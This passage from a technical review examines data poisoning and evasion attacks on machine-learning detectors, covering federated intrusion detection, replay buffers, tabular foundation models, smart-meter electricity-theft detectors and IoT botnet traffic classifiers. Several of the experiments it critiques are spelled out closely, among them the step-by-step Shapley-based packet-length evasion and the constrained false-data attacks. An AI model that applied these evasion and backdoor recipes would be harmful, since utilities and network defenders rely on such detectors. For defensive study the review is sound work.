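Dilution also depends on when the attacker takes part. Mapakshi and colleagues tested classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, and found that attacks had a significant effect, especially when malicious clients were active throughout training or in the later rounds. Honest clients can gradually correct an early attack, but a late one leaves them little time to do so. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of federated learning by Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), describes a standard dataset of handwritten digits as highly sensitive to clients with mislabelled data, even though its classes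 are easy to tell apart.

An earlier intrusion detection experiment seems to show far greater damage. In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024) divided about a million traffic records between two clients and flipped some of the labels at one of them. These are their results for one of two data sets.

| Labels flipped at one client | Accuracy of the combined model |
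|---|---|
| None | 96.8% |
| 1% | 4.3% |
| 3% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 77.4% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 92.0% |

Nowroozi and colleagues concluded that label flipping fails as an attack because the server would notice the drop in accuracy. But unstable training explains the drop better than label flipping does. The drop has no consistent relation to the number of flipped labels, and 1% of false labels at one client should not make a detector wrong about 96% of traffic. The accuracies of 96.8% and 3.2% also add up to 100%, as they would if the network put every record in the larger class in one run and in the smaller class in another.

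The training losses also suggest that the networks had learned little. They ranged from 0.64 to 0.75, close to the loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, for a network that gives each of two classes a probability of one half. Nowroozi and colleagues picked the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at random.

They also altered the most informative feature in some of one client's data and left the labels unchanged. They considered this attack more dangerous because, with 1% of the values altered, accuracy stayed at 96.4% while the attack success rate was 96.3%. With 3% altered, accuracy fell to 4.9% and the success rate to 5.8%. The two figures would move together like this if the "success rate" were the accuracy on altered test records, in which case a high value would mean that the detector still worked.

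### False labels in a replay buffer

A neural network retrained only on new attacks tends to get worse at detecting old ones. One remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of earlier examples that the operator mixes into every update. If an attacker corrupts the stored examples once, the network trains on the corrupted examples in every later update.

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested the effect of flipped labels using 1.1 million traffic records from the public CICIDS2017 dataset. Their detector learned benign traffic and seven kinds of attack in four stages, two classes at a time. With a buffer containing 1% of the training records from each earlier class, its final accuracy was over 99%. When they flipped every label in the buffer, about 6,800 by the last stage, final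 accuracy fell to 0.53%.

The 1% in this experiment is the size of the buffer. Every label in the buffer was false, so the result doesn't show how many false labels a buffer can tolerate. The detector did about as badly with no buffer as with one full of false labels. Without a buffer it finished at 0.52%, which is also the share of test records that belonged to the last two classes it had learned.

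The collapse would probably be less severe in a real network. In this test, benign traffic appeared only in the first stage, so every benign example in later updates came from the buffer. A real detector receives new benign traffic all the time. When Ariffin and colleagues included benign traffic in every stage, even a detector without a buffer finished with 77% accuracy. They did not test flipped labels in that setup.

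An operator would quickly notice an accuracy of 0.53%, but might miss a backdoor. Ariffin and colleagues changed the packet timing of some stored examples and labelled them benign. Overall accuracy stayed at 97.8% or higher, but they estimated that 95–100% of attack records with the same timing passed as benign. They inferred these rates from differences in error counts, and three of the nine estimates exceeded 100%. They attributed these impossible values to the small numbers of altered records and to test data that still contained triggers from earlier stages.

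### Labels supplied with each query

Tabular foundation models need no separate training for each task. A developer trains the model in advance, and the operator gives it labelled rows, called the context, along with the rows to classify. The model uses the context to classify the new rows without changing its parameters. False labels in the context therefore act like false training labels, even though the attacker has no access to the original training.

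In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Each received 2,000 rows of traffic data, half benign and half malicious. Relabelling malicious rows as benign at a rate of 5% left both models more than 99% accurate on CICIDS2017. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, and its accuracy varied widely across the five trials. On traffic from IoT devices, some of it from the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets, TabPFN-2.5 was 99.6% accurate at the 20% rate and TabICL was 86.9% accurate.

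Nassiri and colleagues created a backdoor with only ten rows, setting a few features to ten standard deviations above the mean and labelling the rows benign. When malicious records in CICIDS2017 had the same values for those features, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of them as benign, and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign. Accuracy on unaltered records hardly changed.

XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, showed no damage from either attack, but Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean rows, so its result does not measure how well it withstands false labels.

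The models also withstood an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. When Nassiri and colleagues filled as much as 20% of the context with rows that closely resembled the opposite class, both models stayed at least 99.4% accurate. This finding is compatible with the theoretical results on attacks with correctly labelled examples, in which the adversary aims to cause an error on one particular input. Nassiri and colleagues measured accuracy over all test rows and over the 10% closest to the opposite class, so they could have missed a single targeted error.

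Corrupted context is easier to repair than a corrupted classifier because the false rows never changed the model's parameters. Once the operator finds and removes those rows, they no longer affect the model's answers. The operator would also have to retrain an ordinary classifier.

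## Attacks on electricity-theft detection with smart meters

An electricity thief can mislead a detector without touching its training labels, because the detector classifies customers using readings from their own meters, which a thief can falsify. In experiments since 2020, simulated thieves have reported almost no consumption and still been classified as honest. The detectors in these experiments were trained mostly on simulated thefts, which affects how accurate they seem and how easily they fail.

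### The detectors and their data

A smart meter usually sends a reading every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *EnThM*. A theft detector takes one customer's readings, either a day of half-hourly values or a longer series of daily totals, and classifies them as "honest" or "theft".

Much of the research uses two public data sets. State Grid Corporation of China released the electricity consumption of 42,372 customers over 1,035 days, from January 2014 to October 2016. A smart-meter trial in Ireland recorded half-hourly readings from more than 5,000 customers in 2009 and 2010. *Efficient and Accurate Zero-Day Electricity Theft Detection from Smart Meter Sensor Data* reports 536 days of data, or 25,728 readings, for each household it uses from the trial.

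The Chinese dataset includes data from real thieves, but the Irish dataset contains no known theft. Li and colleagues assume that every Irish customer was honest because all of them agreed to take part in the trial. Nobody seems to have checked this, and any thief among them would be mislabeled as honest.

Early detectors were support vector machines. *Wide and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Electricity Theft*, the paper that accompanies the Chinese data, arranges consumption in a two-dimensional grid. A convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns, can then find breaks in a customer's regular cycle. Recurrent neural networks instead process the values in order and retain information about earlier ones.

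An auto-encoder learns to reproduce days of honest electricity use and flags days it reproduces badly. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, in *Deep Auto-encoder-based Anomaly Detection of Electricity Theft Cyber-attacks in Smart Grids*, used one because it needs no examples of theft. Newer designs combine several parts. For example, *TRANS-DEEP* (2026) passes the output of a recurrent network to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and reports accuracies of 94.7% to 96.3% on three data sets.

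### Six formulas for theft

Utilities confirm few thefts, so researchers usually simulate theft by altering honest readings. Jokar, Arianpoo and Leung proposed the standard formulas in *Electricity Theft Detection in AMI Using Customers’ Consumption Patterns*. In the table, xₜ is the true reading in half-hour t, x̄ is the day's average reading, and α and βₜ are random numbers, usually between 0.1 and 0.8. The last column shows the result of each formula for a household that uses 30 kWh in a day.

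| Reported reading | Effect | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| α·xₜ | One factor shrinks the whole day | 3 to 24 kWh |
| βₜ·xₜ | A new factor shrinks each reading | About 13.5 kWh |
| 0 for part of the day, otherwise xₜ | The meter seems to stop for a while | 30 kWh minus the use in the gap |
| x̄ | Every reading is the same | 30 kWh |
| βₜ·x̄ | Each reading is a random fraction of the average | About 13.5 kWh |
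| x₄₉₋ₜ | The day runs backwards | 30 kWh |

Two of the six formulas leave the total unchanged, so they save money only if the price varies during the day. *Hidden Electricity Theft by Exploiting Multiple-Pricing Scheme in Smart Grids* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack designed for tariffs with varying prices. Suppose a household uses 10 kWh at 30 cents and 20 kWh at 10 cents, which costs $5. If its meter reports all 30 kWh at the cheaper rate, the bill falls to $3, and a detector that checks only daily totals misses the theft.

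*Smart Grid Security* says the range from 0.1 to 0.8 is meant to keep readings from dropping to zero or staying unchanged. The training data produced by the first formula therefore contains no examples of thieves who take less than 20% or more than 90% of the electricity.

### What invented theft does to reported accuracy

The formulas can produce six theft records from each honest daily record, so *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring* (2020) had more malicious than honest data. Li and colleagues falsified half of their 180,000 daily records. The more recent *Cyber-resilient machine learning framework for accurate individual load forecasting and anomaly detection* also manipulated half of its data for testing. By comparison, about 3.4% of the Spanish cases described earlier involved a loss.

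This difference hardly affects the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, but it changes how many alarms are correct. *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids*, by Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin, gives a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 11% for Jokar's detector, which trained a support vector machine for each customer. The accuracy and false-alarm rate of Li and colleagues' recurrent network imply a detection rate of 97.6%. The third detector in the table comes from *Electricity theft detection method based on improved Wasserstein generative adversarial network*, by Yan, Wang and Wang (2026), who used a power company's real data and added thefts generated by a neural network.

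| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms if 50% are thefts | Correct alarms if 3.4% are thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines (Jokar) | 94% | 11% | 90% | 23% |
| Recurrent network (Li) | 97.6% | 2.6% | 97% | 57% |
| Newest detector (Yan) | 92.7% | 1.7% | 98% | 66% |

Yan and colleagues' overall accuracy of 95.54% is consistent with their two rates only if about half of the test cases were thefts. The share of theft in their test was therefore unrealistic, even though they used real data.

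False alarms also add up when a detector classifies each day separately. At a false-alarm rate of 2.58%, the recurrent network would flag an average honest household about nine times a year. A utility could not send a technician each time, so it would have to wait for repeated alarms from the same customer.

How researchers balance their data can further inflate the results. Takiddin and colleagues had six malicious versions of each honest day, so they added synthetic honest days by interpolating between existing ones. Evening out the classes would have required about five synthetic honest days for every real one. For most of the detectors, they balanced the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so a synthetic test day could lie between two real training days.

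A detector may also learn patterns specific to a formula instead of patterns found in real theft. The fourth formula produces 48 identical readings in a day, which no household has, so it is easy to recognise, but a real thief has no reason to use it.

### The thief's problem

The thief wants the smallest bill that the detector accepts. If a₁ to a₄₈ are the readings the meter reports and f is the detector, Li and colleagues write the problem as

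minimise a₁ + a₂ + … + a₄₈

subject to f(a) = "honest" and aₜ ≥ 0 for every t.

This problem does not include the thief's true consumption, so the thief can report a day of readings unrelated to it.

If a household uses 30 kWh a day and a detector flags any reported daily total below 12 kWh, a thief who makes the meter report 9 kWh steals 21 kWh but triggers an alarm. The thief can avoid the alarm by making the meter report 12 kWh, which reduces the theft by 3 kWh a day, to 18 kWh.

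A thief who reports 12 kWh still pays for 40% of the electricity. Raising the threshold to 15 kWh would limit the theft to 15 kWh, but it would also flag every honest household that uses between 12 and 15 kWh. Strategic classification involves the same trade-off.

A detector that takes 48 separate values as input divides "honest" from "theft" along a complicated surface, not at a single threshold. Somewhere along that surface, it may accept readings whose total is far below what any honest household would use. The 2020 attacks search for such readings.

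### Two attacks on neural networks in 2020

The thief in *SearchFromFree* can set every reading of one meter but has no access to the utility's classifier or training data, so the thief trains a substitute classifier on other consumption data. The attack starts from a day with almost no consumption and raises the readings in small steps until the substitute classifies them as honest. It penalizes total consumption to keep the bill low and sets any negative reading to zero.

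Li and colleagues tested this on three detectors. The simplest, a feed-forward network, processes all 48 values at once. The table gives the share of false days that each detector still caught and the average consumption reported for those days. Normal days in the data averaged 32.05 kWh.

| Detector | Accuracy before the attack | White-box attack: caught, reported | Black-box attack: caught, reported |
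|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 97.5% | 0.5%, 0.17 kWh | 21%, 0.28 kWh |
| Convolutional network | 93.5% | 0.2%, 0.18 kWh | 31%, 1.59 kWh |
| Feed-forward network | 86.9% | 0%, 0.76 kWh | 0%, 0.75 kWh |

A simpler attack, in which the thief multiplied all true readings by the same factor, evaded detection more than 65% of the time only when the reported consumption exceeded 20 kWh a day. Random readings were even less effective, because the recurrent and convolutional networks caught over 95% of them.

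The false bills are so small that other checks should catch them. A daily total of 0.28 kWh is an average of 12 watts, less than a refrigerator uses. The 12 kWh threshold in the example above would stop nearly all of these attacks, but it would cause false alarms for small or empty homes. The detectors also processed only one day of data at a time, so they could not detect that a household's consumption had fallen by 99%.

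Repeating the attack can also make the thief easier to detect. If the recurrent network caught 21% of falsified days throughout the year, as it did under the black-box attack, it would flag the thief on about 77 days, compared with nine for an honest household. A utility would then find the thief by counting alarms per customer. Counting alarms would not expose a thief who attacked the feed-forward network, which caught none of the falsified days but flagged 10% of honest ones.

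The same researchers, Li, Yang and Sun, tested other attack methods in a longer paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020). They again started from days with almost no consumption, and all three detectors caught every one of these starting days.

With a substitute model, the fast gradient sign method got more than 90% of false days past the recurrent network at 2.9 kWh and all of them past the feed-forward network at 1.4 kWh, but at most 32% past the convolutional network. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a classifier's boundary, defeated all three detectors at less than 1 kWh when the thief had full access, but the recurrent and convolutional networks caught every false day when the thief used a substitute.

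DeepFool fails against the utility's detector because it stops as soon as the substitute model misclassifies the false readings. Those readings lie just beyond the substitute's decision boundary, and the detector's boundary is slightly different. Li and colleagues designed a version that continues for a fixed number of steps, so the thief pays for a few extra kilowatt-hours but has a margin for error. Its daily readings totaled under 4 kWh and evaded the convolutional network more than 70% of the time, whereas DeepFool's totaled about 0.1 kWh and never did.

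The attack's success depends on the number and size of its steps, which a real thief would have to choose without seeing the output of the utility's detector. Li and colleagues argue that the thief could choose them by testing attacks on the substitute model, because these settings affected the substitute and the target similarly.

### Smaller thefts that look more ordinary

Other attacks begin with the household's true readings and change them only slightly. In Takiddin and colleagues' example, a white-box attacker steals an average of 5 kWh a day and uses the detector's gradients to decide how to alter each reading. Two existing methods lowered the detection rates of four standard detectors by 12–20%. A new method, which adjusts each change to the neighbouring readings, lowered them by 18–23%.

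These averages understate how often the altered readings went undetected, because those readings made up at most 15% of the test data. If half of the test data were thefts, the altered readings were at most 30% of the thefts. A fall of 20 percentage points in the overall detection rate would then mean that about two-thirds of the altered readings went undetected.

Takiddin and colleagues also report that the attacks raised the false-alarm rate by about 20%, which is hard to explain. False alarms occur only on honest readings, so an evasion attack on malicious readings cannot change the rate unless the detector or the honest test data also change.

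In *Adversarial measurements for convolutional neural network-based energy theft detection model*, Nirmal, Patil and Shinde (2025) created false readings to attack a convolutional network combined with AdaBoost, a method that adds up the votes of many weak classifiers. In *Robust ConvLSTM Model With Deep Reinforcement Learning for Stealth Attack Detection*, Alkuwari, Albaseer and colleagues (2025) studied theft detection under stealth attacks on smart grids.

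Zhang et al. added a constraint that keeps false readings within the overall pattern of genuine data. They attacked six theft detectors with full or partial knowledge of the model. Two standard defences improved accuracy under this attack by 16.26% and 9.87%, much less than under other attacks.

### When readings have to agree with one another

A household thief faces few physical constraints when falsifying readings, because one meter's readings at different times do not have to satisfy any fixed relation. Sensors in a power grid or water plant, however, often measure related quantities, so an operator can reject readings that contradict each other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *ConAML* how an attacker can keep false readings consistent with such relations.

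In the simplest example, three meters sit at a junction in a circuit. The current through meter 1 must equal the sum of the currents through meters 2 and 3, for instance 10 = 6 + 4. If the attacker raises meter 2 by 2 and lowers meter 3 by 1, meter 1 must rise by 1, which gives 11 = 8 + 3. The attacker must keep this balance even if a lower value on meter 1 would do more to fool the classifier.

For any number of linear relations, the true measurements m satisfy Φm = c, where the matrix Φ contains the coefficients and c the constants. If the attacker adds a change δ, the new measurements satisfy the same relations exactly when

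Φδ = 0.

The attack uses the classifier's gradient to choose as many changes as this equation leaves free, then calculates the rest from the equation. Some relations are inequalities, such as a limit on the water flow through one pipe relative to another. For these, the attack moves freely until it would break a limit, then moves along that limit.

The attacker controls only some of the sensors and cannot read the others. The attack therefore takes many plausible values for the hidden sensors from older data and searches for one change that fools the substitute model for most of those values.

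Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated power grid whose detector of false data was 98.3% accurate. When a black-box attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 of the 46 measurements, the detector caught 14.4%, 4.3% and 28.1% of the false data, respectively. Controlling more sensors did not always help the attacker, who then had more relations to satisfy. The calculation took less than a quarter of a second, well within the two to four seconds between readings in traditional grid systems. In a water-treatment plant, a detector that was 97.2% accurate before the attack caught less than 2.5% of the false flow readings.

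The power-grid test also shows why checking the constraints is important. An earlier attack trained an auto-encoder to imitate normal measurements and evaded the detector every time. But more than 90% of its false measurements broke the physical relations, so a conventional check would have removed them.

*ConAML* assumes that the attacker knows the relations among the compromised sensors. The attacker in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* estimates these relations from the sensors' past readings. One neural network generates false measurements, another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and a penalty discourages measurements that break the estimated relations.

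On a simulated 300-node grid where the attacker controlled 10% to 100% of the sensors, the attack evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84.28% of the time on average. It evaded two conventional checks 83.45% and 86.02% of the time, and distorted the operator's estimate of where electricity was used by 22.31%. The learned relations are approximate, so they cannot guarantee evasion, and readings from sensors outside the attacker's control may still reveal a contradiction.

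Similar constraints can apply to an electricity thief, although neither attack targets a household's bill. If the utility measures the electricity entering a neighbourhood, the household readings plus losses have to match that total. A thief who lowers one meter's readings must then raise someone else's by the same amount or leave a mismatch between the two totals.

### Teaching the detector to accept theft

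A thief who controls a meter can also supply false training data. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a survey of such attacks on power grids, cites research in which poisoned meter data misled theft detectors in smart neighbourhoods. *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (2023) describes an experiment on the Irish data that tested poisoning against both detectors trained for one customer and general ones.

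A thief may control all the data used to train a customer-specific detector. A general detector learns from thousands of customers, so one thief's readings have much less influence. Suppose a customer-specific detector flags any day below 80% of the customer's average for the previous month. A household that uses 30 kWh a day could reduce its reported consumption by 15% each month and, after six months, report about 11 kWh without triggering an alarm. A comparison with the same month of the previous year, or with similar households, would reveal the decline. Later research has tried to harden theft detectors against poisoning.

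Federated learning would give a thief another way to influence a general detector. *Deep Anomaly Detection Framework Utilizing Federated Learning for Electricity Theft Zero-Day Cyberattacks* models adversaries as customers who lower their reported readings, using methods that include the six standard formulas. If a thief's meter also trained on its false readings, averaging would dilute its update among thousands of others, unless the thief exaggerated the update or many thieves sent similar ones.

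### How people steal electricity

Most of these attacks require precise control over the readings, while the usual methods of theft are crude. Thieves bypass the meter with illegal wiring or tamper with the meter itself. *Research on Blockchain-Enabled Smart Grid for Anti-Theft Electricity Securing Peer-to-Peer Transactions* lists tampering methods such as reversing or disconnecting the meter, disturbing it with a strong magnet and damaging its coils. Inspectors look for signs such as broken seals, but the damage is not always visible.

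A magnet or an illegal wire removes some of the consumption from the readings and leaves the rest in roughly its natural pattern, much like the first three formulas. It does not let the thief choose each of the day's 48 values. The closest adversary in the 2020 experiments multiplied all readings by one factor and had to report more than 20 kWh to have a good chance of evading detection.

To control individual readings, a thief would need access to the meter's software or its data link. Li and colleagues consider this plausible and mention online videos about hacking smart meters. But they simulate the thieves in their experiments and cite no real thief who calculated readings to fool a classifier. Some industrial thieves steal only at certain hours, which they choose based on electricity prices and the risk of discovery, but this requires no knowledge of a classifier.

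The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A utility usually confirms theft by inspecting a customer, and if it uses its detector to choose whom to inspect, a thief who fools the detector stays in the records as an honest customer.

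## Attacks on botnet detectors that read network traffic

Unlike a thief who controls a meter and can report almost any readings, a botnet operator can change a detector's measurements only by sending different packets. In one experiment that ignored this limit, the detection rate fell to zero. Attacks limited to changes that malware could make usually get less traffic past the detector, but still far more than undisguised malware would.

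### What a botnet detector sees

An infected device scans for other devices to infect, exchanges messages with a command-and-control server, and takes part in attacks such as floods. A detector can classify this traffic one packet or one connection at a time.

Alani, Mashatan and Miri (2023), in *Adversarial Explainability*, attacked a packet-by-packet detector. The detector reads seven values from each packet: two measures of its length, three port numbers, a set of flags and a counter that limits how many routers the packet may pass through. It can raise an alarm after a single packet but has no timing information.

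A flow detector classifies a connection after a program called a flow exporter has summarised it. The detectors in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* use 13 flow features, including the duration, the packets and bytes sent, and the packets per second. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (Novo, 2020) uses 86, including response times and counts of retransmitted data.

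### Three public datasets

Much of the research on IoT botnets relies on three datasets, all from test networks.

| Dataset | Source of the traffic | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | Nine commercial devices that researchers infected with Mirai and BASHLITE | Only two families of malware, and records that overlap |
| Bot-IoT | A simulated network at UNSW Canberra in Australia | Almost no benign traffic, and attacks from the researchers' own machines |
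| ToN-IoT | A larger test network at the same university, with many virtual machines | Many attacks that have little to do with botnets, such as ransomware |

The N-BaIoT dataset contains about seven million records with 115 features each (Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues, 2021, *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*). The features are running statistics over time windows of up to a minute, updated with every packet, so neighbouring records describe mostly the same packets. If researchers split the records at random into training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of training examples, which makes any detector look better than it is.

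Bot-IoT contains little benign traffic, which distorted the label-flipping results described earlier. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* used more than 48,000 Bot-IoT records and describes them as a balanced mix of benign and malicious traffic. The standard 5% extract of Bot-IoT has only a few hundred benign records, too few to make up half of that sample, and the paper does not explain where the others came from.

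Test networks also make detection easier because a few machines carry out all the attacks. A detector can then learn patterns specific to those machines, such as the ports they use, instead of the behaviour of malware.

### Why traffic features cannot move freely

Network flow features depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them independently the way they can change pixels in an image. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* sorts these features by how much control a botnet operator has over them.

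| Control | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Indirect, through the features above | Total packets, total bytes, three packet rates |
| None | Packets received, bytes received, protocol, both port numbers |

Suppose an infected camera sends 10 packets and receives 6 in 4 seconds, a rate of 4 packets per second. If the malware delays its last packet by a second, the duration rises to 5 seconds and the rate has to fall to 3.2. The fast gradient sign method changes each feature separately, so it might lengthen the connection, lower the packet count and still raise the rate, a combination no real connection could have.

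Even the features in the last row may change. When a device sends an extra packet over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, it normally gets an acknowledgement back, which increases the number of packets received.

Some features are also much easier to raise than to lower. Malware can add padding, send meaningless packets or keep a connection open, but it can send less only by compressing its messages or omitting some. The altered traffic must still carry out the attack. A scanner that waits an extra second at each address needs almost 28 hours longer to check 100,000 addresses one after another, and adding pauses to a flood weakens it.

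### From feature vectors to packets

Novo measured how much these limits matter, using recordings of real malware traffic from 2016 to 2019. Most came from TrickBot, banking malware that infects ordinary computers, not IoT devices. A neural network learned to separate encrypted command traffic from other encrypted connections. On a balanced test set, it missed 2.7% of malicious connections and raised false alarms on 7.3% of normal ones.

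The attacker in this experiment knows the detector completely but does not want to rewrite the malware, so they put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, at one or both ends of the connection. The proxy can hold back the packets that close a connection or add packets that the other end ignores. It can therefore increase the duration and the counts but not reduce them.

Novo applied the fast gradient sign method with increasingly strict limits.

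| Permitted change | What Novo altered | Malicious connections missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.7% |
| All 86 features, up or down | Feature vector | 95.0% |
| Duration, up or down | Feature vector | 58.8% |
| Duration, up only | Feature vector | 35.5% |
| Duration, up only | Recorded packets | 26.1% |
| Duration, packets and bytes, up only | Feature vector | 58.9% |

For the test on recorded packets, Novo delayed the last four packets of each connection and then recalculated all the features. The attack became less effective, probably because the delay also changed other features, such as response times. Novo did not run malware even for this test, and did not build packets for the attacks that altered more than the duration.

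A cruder attack that did not use gradients often worked better than the gradient method. Making every malicious connection five times as long raised the share that went undetected to 57.9%, and making it 100 times as long raised the share to 91.9%. The gradient method sometimes required a shorter connection, which the proxy could not produce, so those connections stayed unchanged.

The gradient attack could also change features substantially. Novo scaled each feature by dividing it by its maximum and taking the square root, then let the attack add at most 0.3 to the result. A connection that lasts 1% as long as the longest one has a scaled value of 0.1. Adding 0.3 raises this to 0.4, which corresponds to 16% of the maximum, so the connection becomes 16 times as long. Malware that opens and closes connections all day could then contact its server less often.

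Even without an attack, the detector's false-alarm rate is a weakness. If one connection in 1,000 were malicious, only about one alarm in 76 would be correct. Novo's labels are also uncertain. A connection was labeled malicious if the certificate identifying the server was on a public blocklist, and normal otherwise. Since the recordings came from infected machines, some of the "normal" connections probably led to control servers that weren't on the blocklist.

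### One feature and no detections

Alani and colleagues needed to change only one feature to attack their botnet detector, which used XGBoost and about 920,000 packets from a test network of devices such as smart lights and cameras. Before the attack, the detector caught 99.7% of malicious packets, with a false-alarm rate of 0.21%.

The attack uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that estimates how much each feature pushes a particular prediction towards one class. Operators use such explanations to check a detector's reasoning, but they also point an attacker to its weak spots. The attack has three steps:

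- Find the feature with the largest average influence, which here was the packet's total length.
- Find the benign packet whose length did most to make it look benign. It was 191 bytes long, and by the method's estimate this length divided the odds of "malicious" by about 890.
- Set the length of every malicious packet to 191 bytes.

The detector then missed all 228,251 malicious packets. Botnets mostly send short packets, to scan or to show that a device is still connected, so the detector had learned to treat short packets as suspicious.

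The attack by Alani and colleagues is white-box by the usual definition, although they describe it as black-box, because they calculated the Shapley values with a method that reads the trained detector's decision trees. A real attacker would have to steal the detector or try the method on a substitute model, which they did not test.

The altered records are also inconsistent, because Alani and colleagues changed the total length but not the length stated in the packet's internet header. The detector reads both, and on an Ethernet network the total is normally 14 bytes larger, except for very short packets. They suggest that malware could add padding, but the first router removes padding outside the internet packet, and padding inside it changes both lengths. Padding also cannot shorten a packet of more than 191 bytes.

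An operator could catch the tested version of the attack with one rule that compares the two lengths. A version that keeps the two lengths consistent might still work, because the second length had the least influence of all seven features.

### D2TC and its countermeasure

The attack in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, published in March 2026, changes only the three features that an operator controls directly. It is called D2TC, short for "distance to target center", because it moves malicious records towards the average benign record.

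If x is a feature's original value and M is its average in benign traffic, the value after step t is roughly

x + c·t·(M − x),

where c is a small constant. Suppose c is 0.05, a malicious connection lasts 1 second and benign ones last 5 seconds on average. The first step lengthens the connection to 1.2 seconds and the second to 1.4. At each step the attack tries all seven combinations of the three features, starting with duration alone, and corrects any impossible values. It stops when a substitute model classifies the record as benign, or gives up after ten steps.

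The attacker has no access to the detector and trains a substitute model on separate data. But that data is the other half of the same dataset, so it resembles the defender's data more closely than traffic from another network would.

All the detectors scored above 90% on unaltered traffic. On Bot-IoT, D2TC reduced XGBoost's detection rate for floods from many sources from 100% to 14%. On ToN-IoT, it reduced XGBoost's rate for these floods from 96% to 38%. It also reduced every detector's rate on ToN-IoT for backdoors, which give an intruder lasting access to a machine, from over 90% to under 10%. D2TC needed only one step for many records, and the average change in duration was at most about 1.2 seconds.

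These changes are more plausible than edits to all features, but the experiments altered recorded values without replaying any traffic, so they do not show that a flood would still work after the change. A one-second delay may matter to a flood made up of many very short connections, though it hardly matters to a backdoor that waits for commands.

The same paper proposes a filter that inspects traffic before it reaches the detector. It consists of 13 small classifiers, one per feature, each trained to tell D2TC's records from unaltered ones. Classifiers that did better on separate data get more weight. The paper tests two ways of combining their outputs. The Bayesian rule amounts to a weighted average of their probabilities, while the Dempster–Shafer rule treats each output as evidence, so matching outputs reinforce one another. The table gives the average detection rate for altered traffic.

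| Detector | No filter | Bayesian rule | Dempster–Shafer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

At least a quarter of the altered traffic still gets through, even though the filter was trained on examples of this attack and the attacker did not adapt to the filter. Each small classifier receives only one feature, so it cannot detect contradictions between features. The paper does not report how often the filter rejects benign traffic. It argues that performance on ordinary traffic stays the same because the detector does not change, but a filter in front of the detector can raise its own false alarms.

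Adding the Bayesian filter lowered the detection rate from 50% to 39% for one pairing of substitute and detector. This is hard to explain because an additional filter should only raise the rate.

### A robustness test with broken packets

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked which type of classifier best withstands small changes to its input in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used 1.2 million records from ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset with 11 kinds of attack. They had full access to two neural networks, which they attacked with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, a stronger method that takes 40 small steps. A random forest has no gradients, so they tested it on the records they had altered to fool the first network.

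| Test data | "CNN" | Recurrent network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| One-step attack, limit 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 40-step attack, limit 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| 40-step attack, limit 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The figures are accuracies, and the limits are in standard deviations of each feature. Raj and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on ordinary data can be misleading. They recommend the network they call a CNN for real use, although it consists of fully connected layers and has no convolution.

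Their limitations section weakens that recommendation by stating that all their gradient attacks result in "broken network packet samples", although an earlier section calls the changes plausible for a real attacker. If no malware can send the altered traffic, the ranking shows which classifier is most sensitive to certain changes in its input numbers, not which one a botnet would find hardest to evade.

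Accuracy is also the wrong measure of evasion here. Raj and colleagues altered the benign records too, which a botnet operator has no reason to do. They counted mistaking one attack for another as an error, even though the classifier would still have raised an alarm.

Benign records made up 26.9% of the test data, so a program that labelled everything benign would have had an accuracy of 26.9%. The forest's accuracy under attack was almost exactly the same, which suggests a dangerous failure in which it labelled nearly all traffic benign, including the malicious traffic.

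The choice of features may explain both the forest's near-perfect performance before the attack and its collapse afterward. The 30 features include an identifier for each connection and the time of the recording. If the researchers who built the dataset ran each attack at a certain hour, a forest could identify attacks by their recording time. In a recording spread evenly over five days, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations moves a record by about 21 minutes, which may be enough to put it in a different attack's time slot. Raj and colleagues did not test the forest without these features. Malware cannot change the clock of the machine that records its traffic, so a real attack would not exploit this weakness in the same way.

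### When an attack transfers to another model

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* tested how well D2TC transfers from a substitute to the real detector, using every pairing of four model types. The table gives the detection rate.

| Detector | Nearest-neighbour substitute | Random-forest substitute | Decision-tree substitute | XGBoost substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 47% | 50% | 51% |
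| Random forest | 56% | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| Decision tree | 55% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
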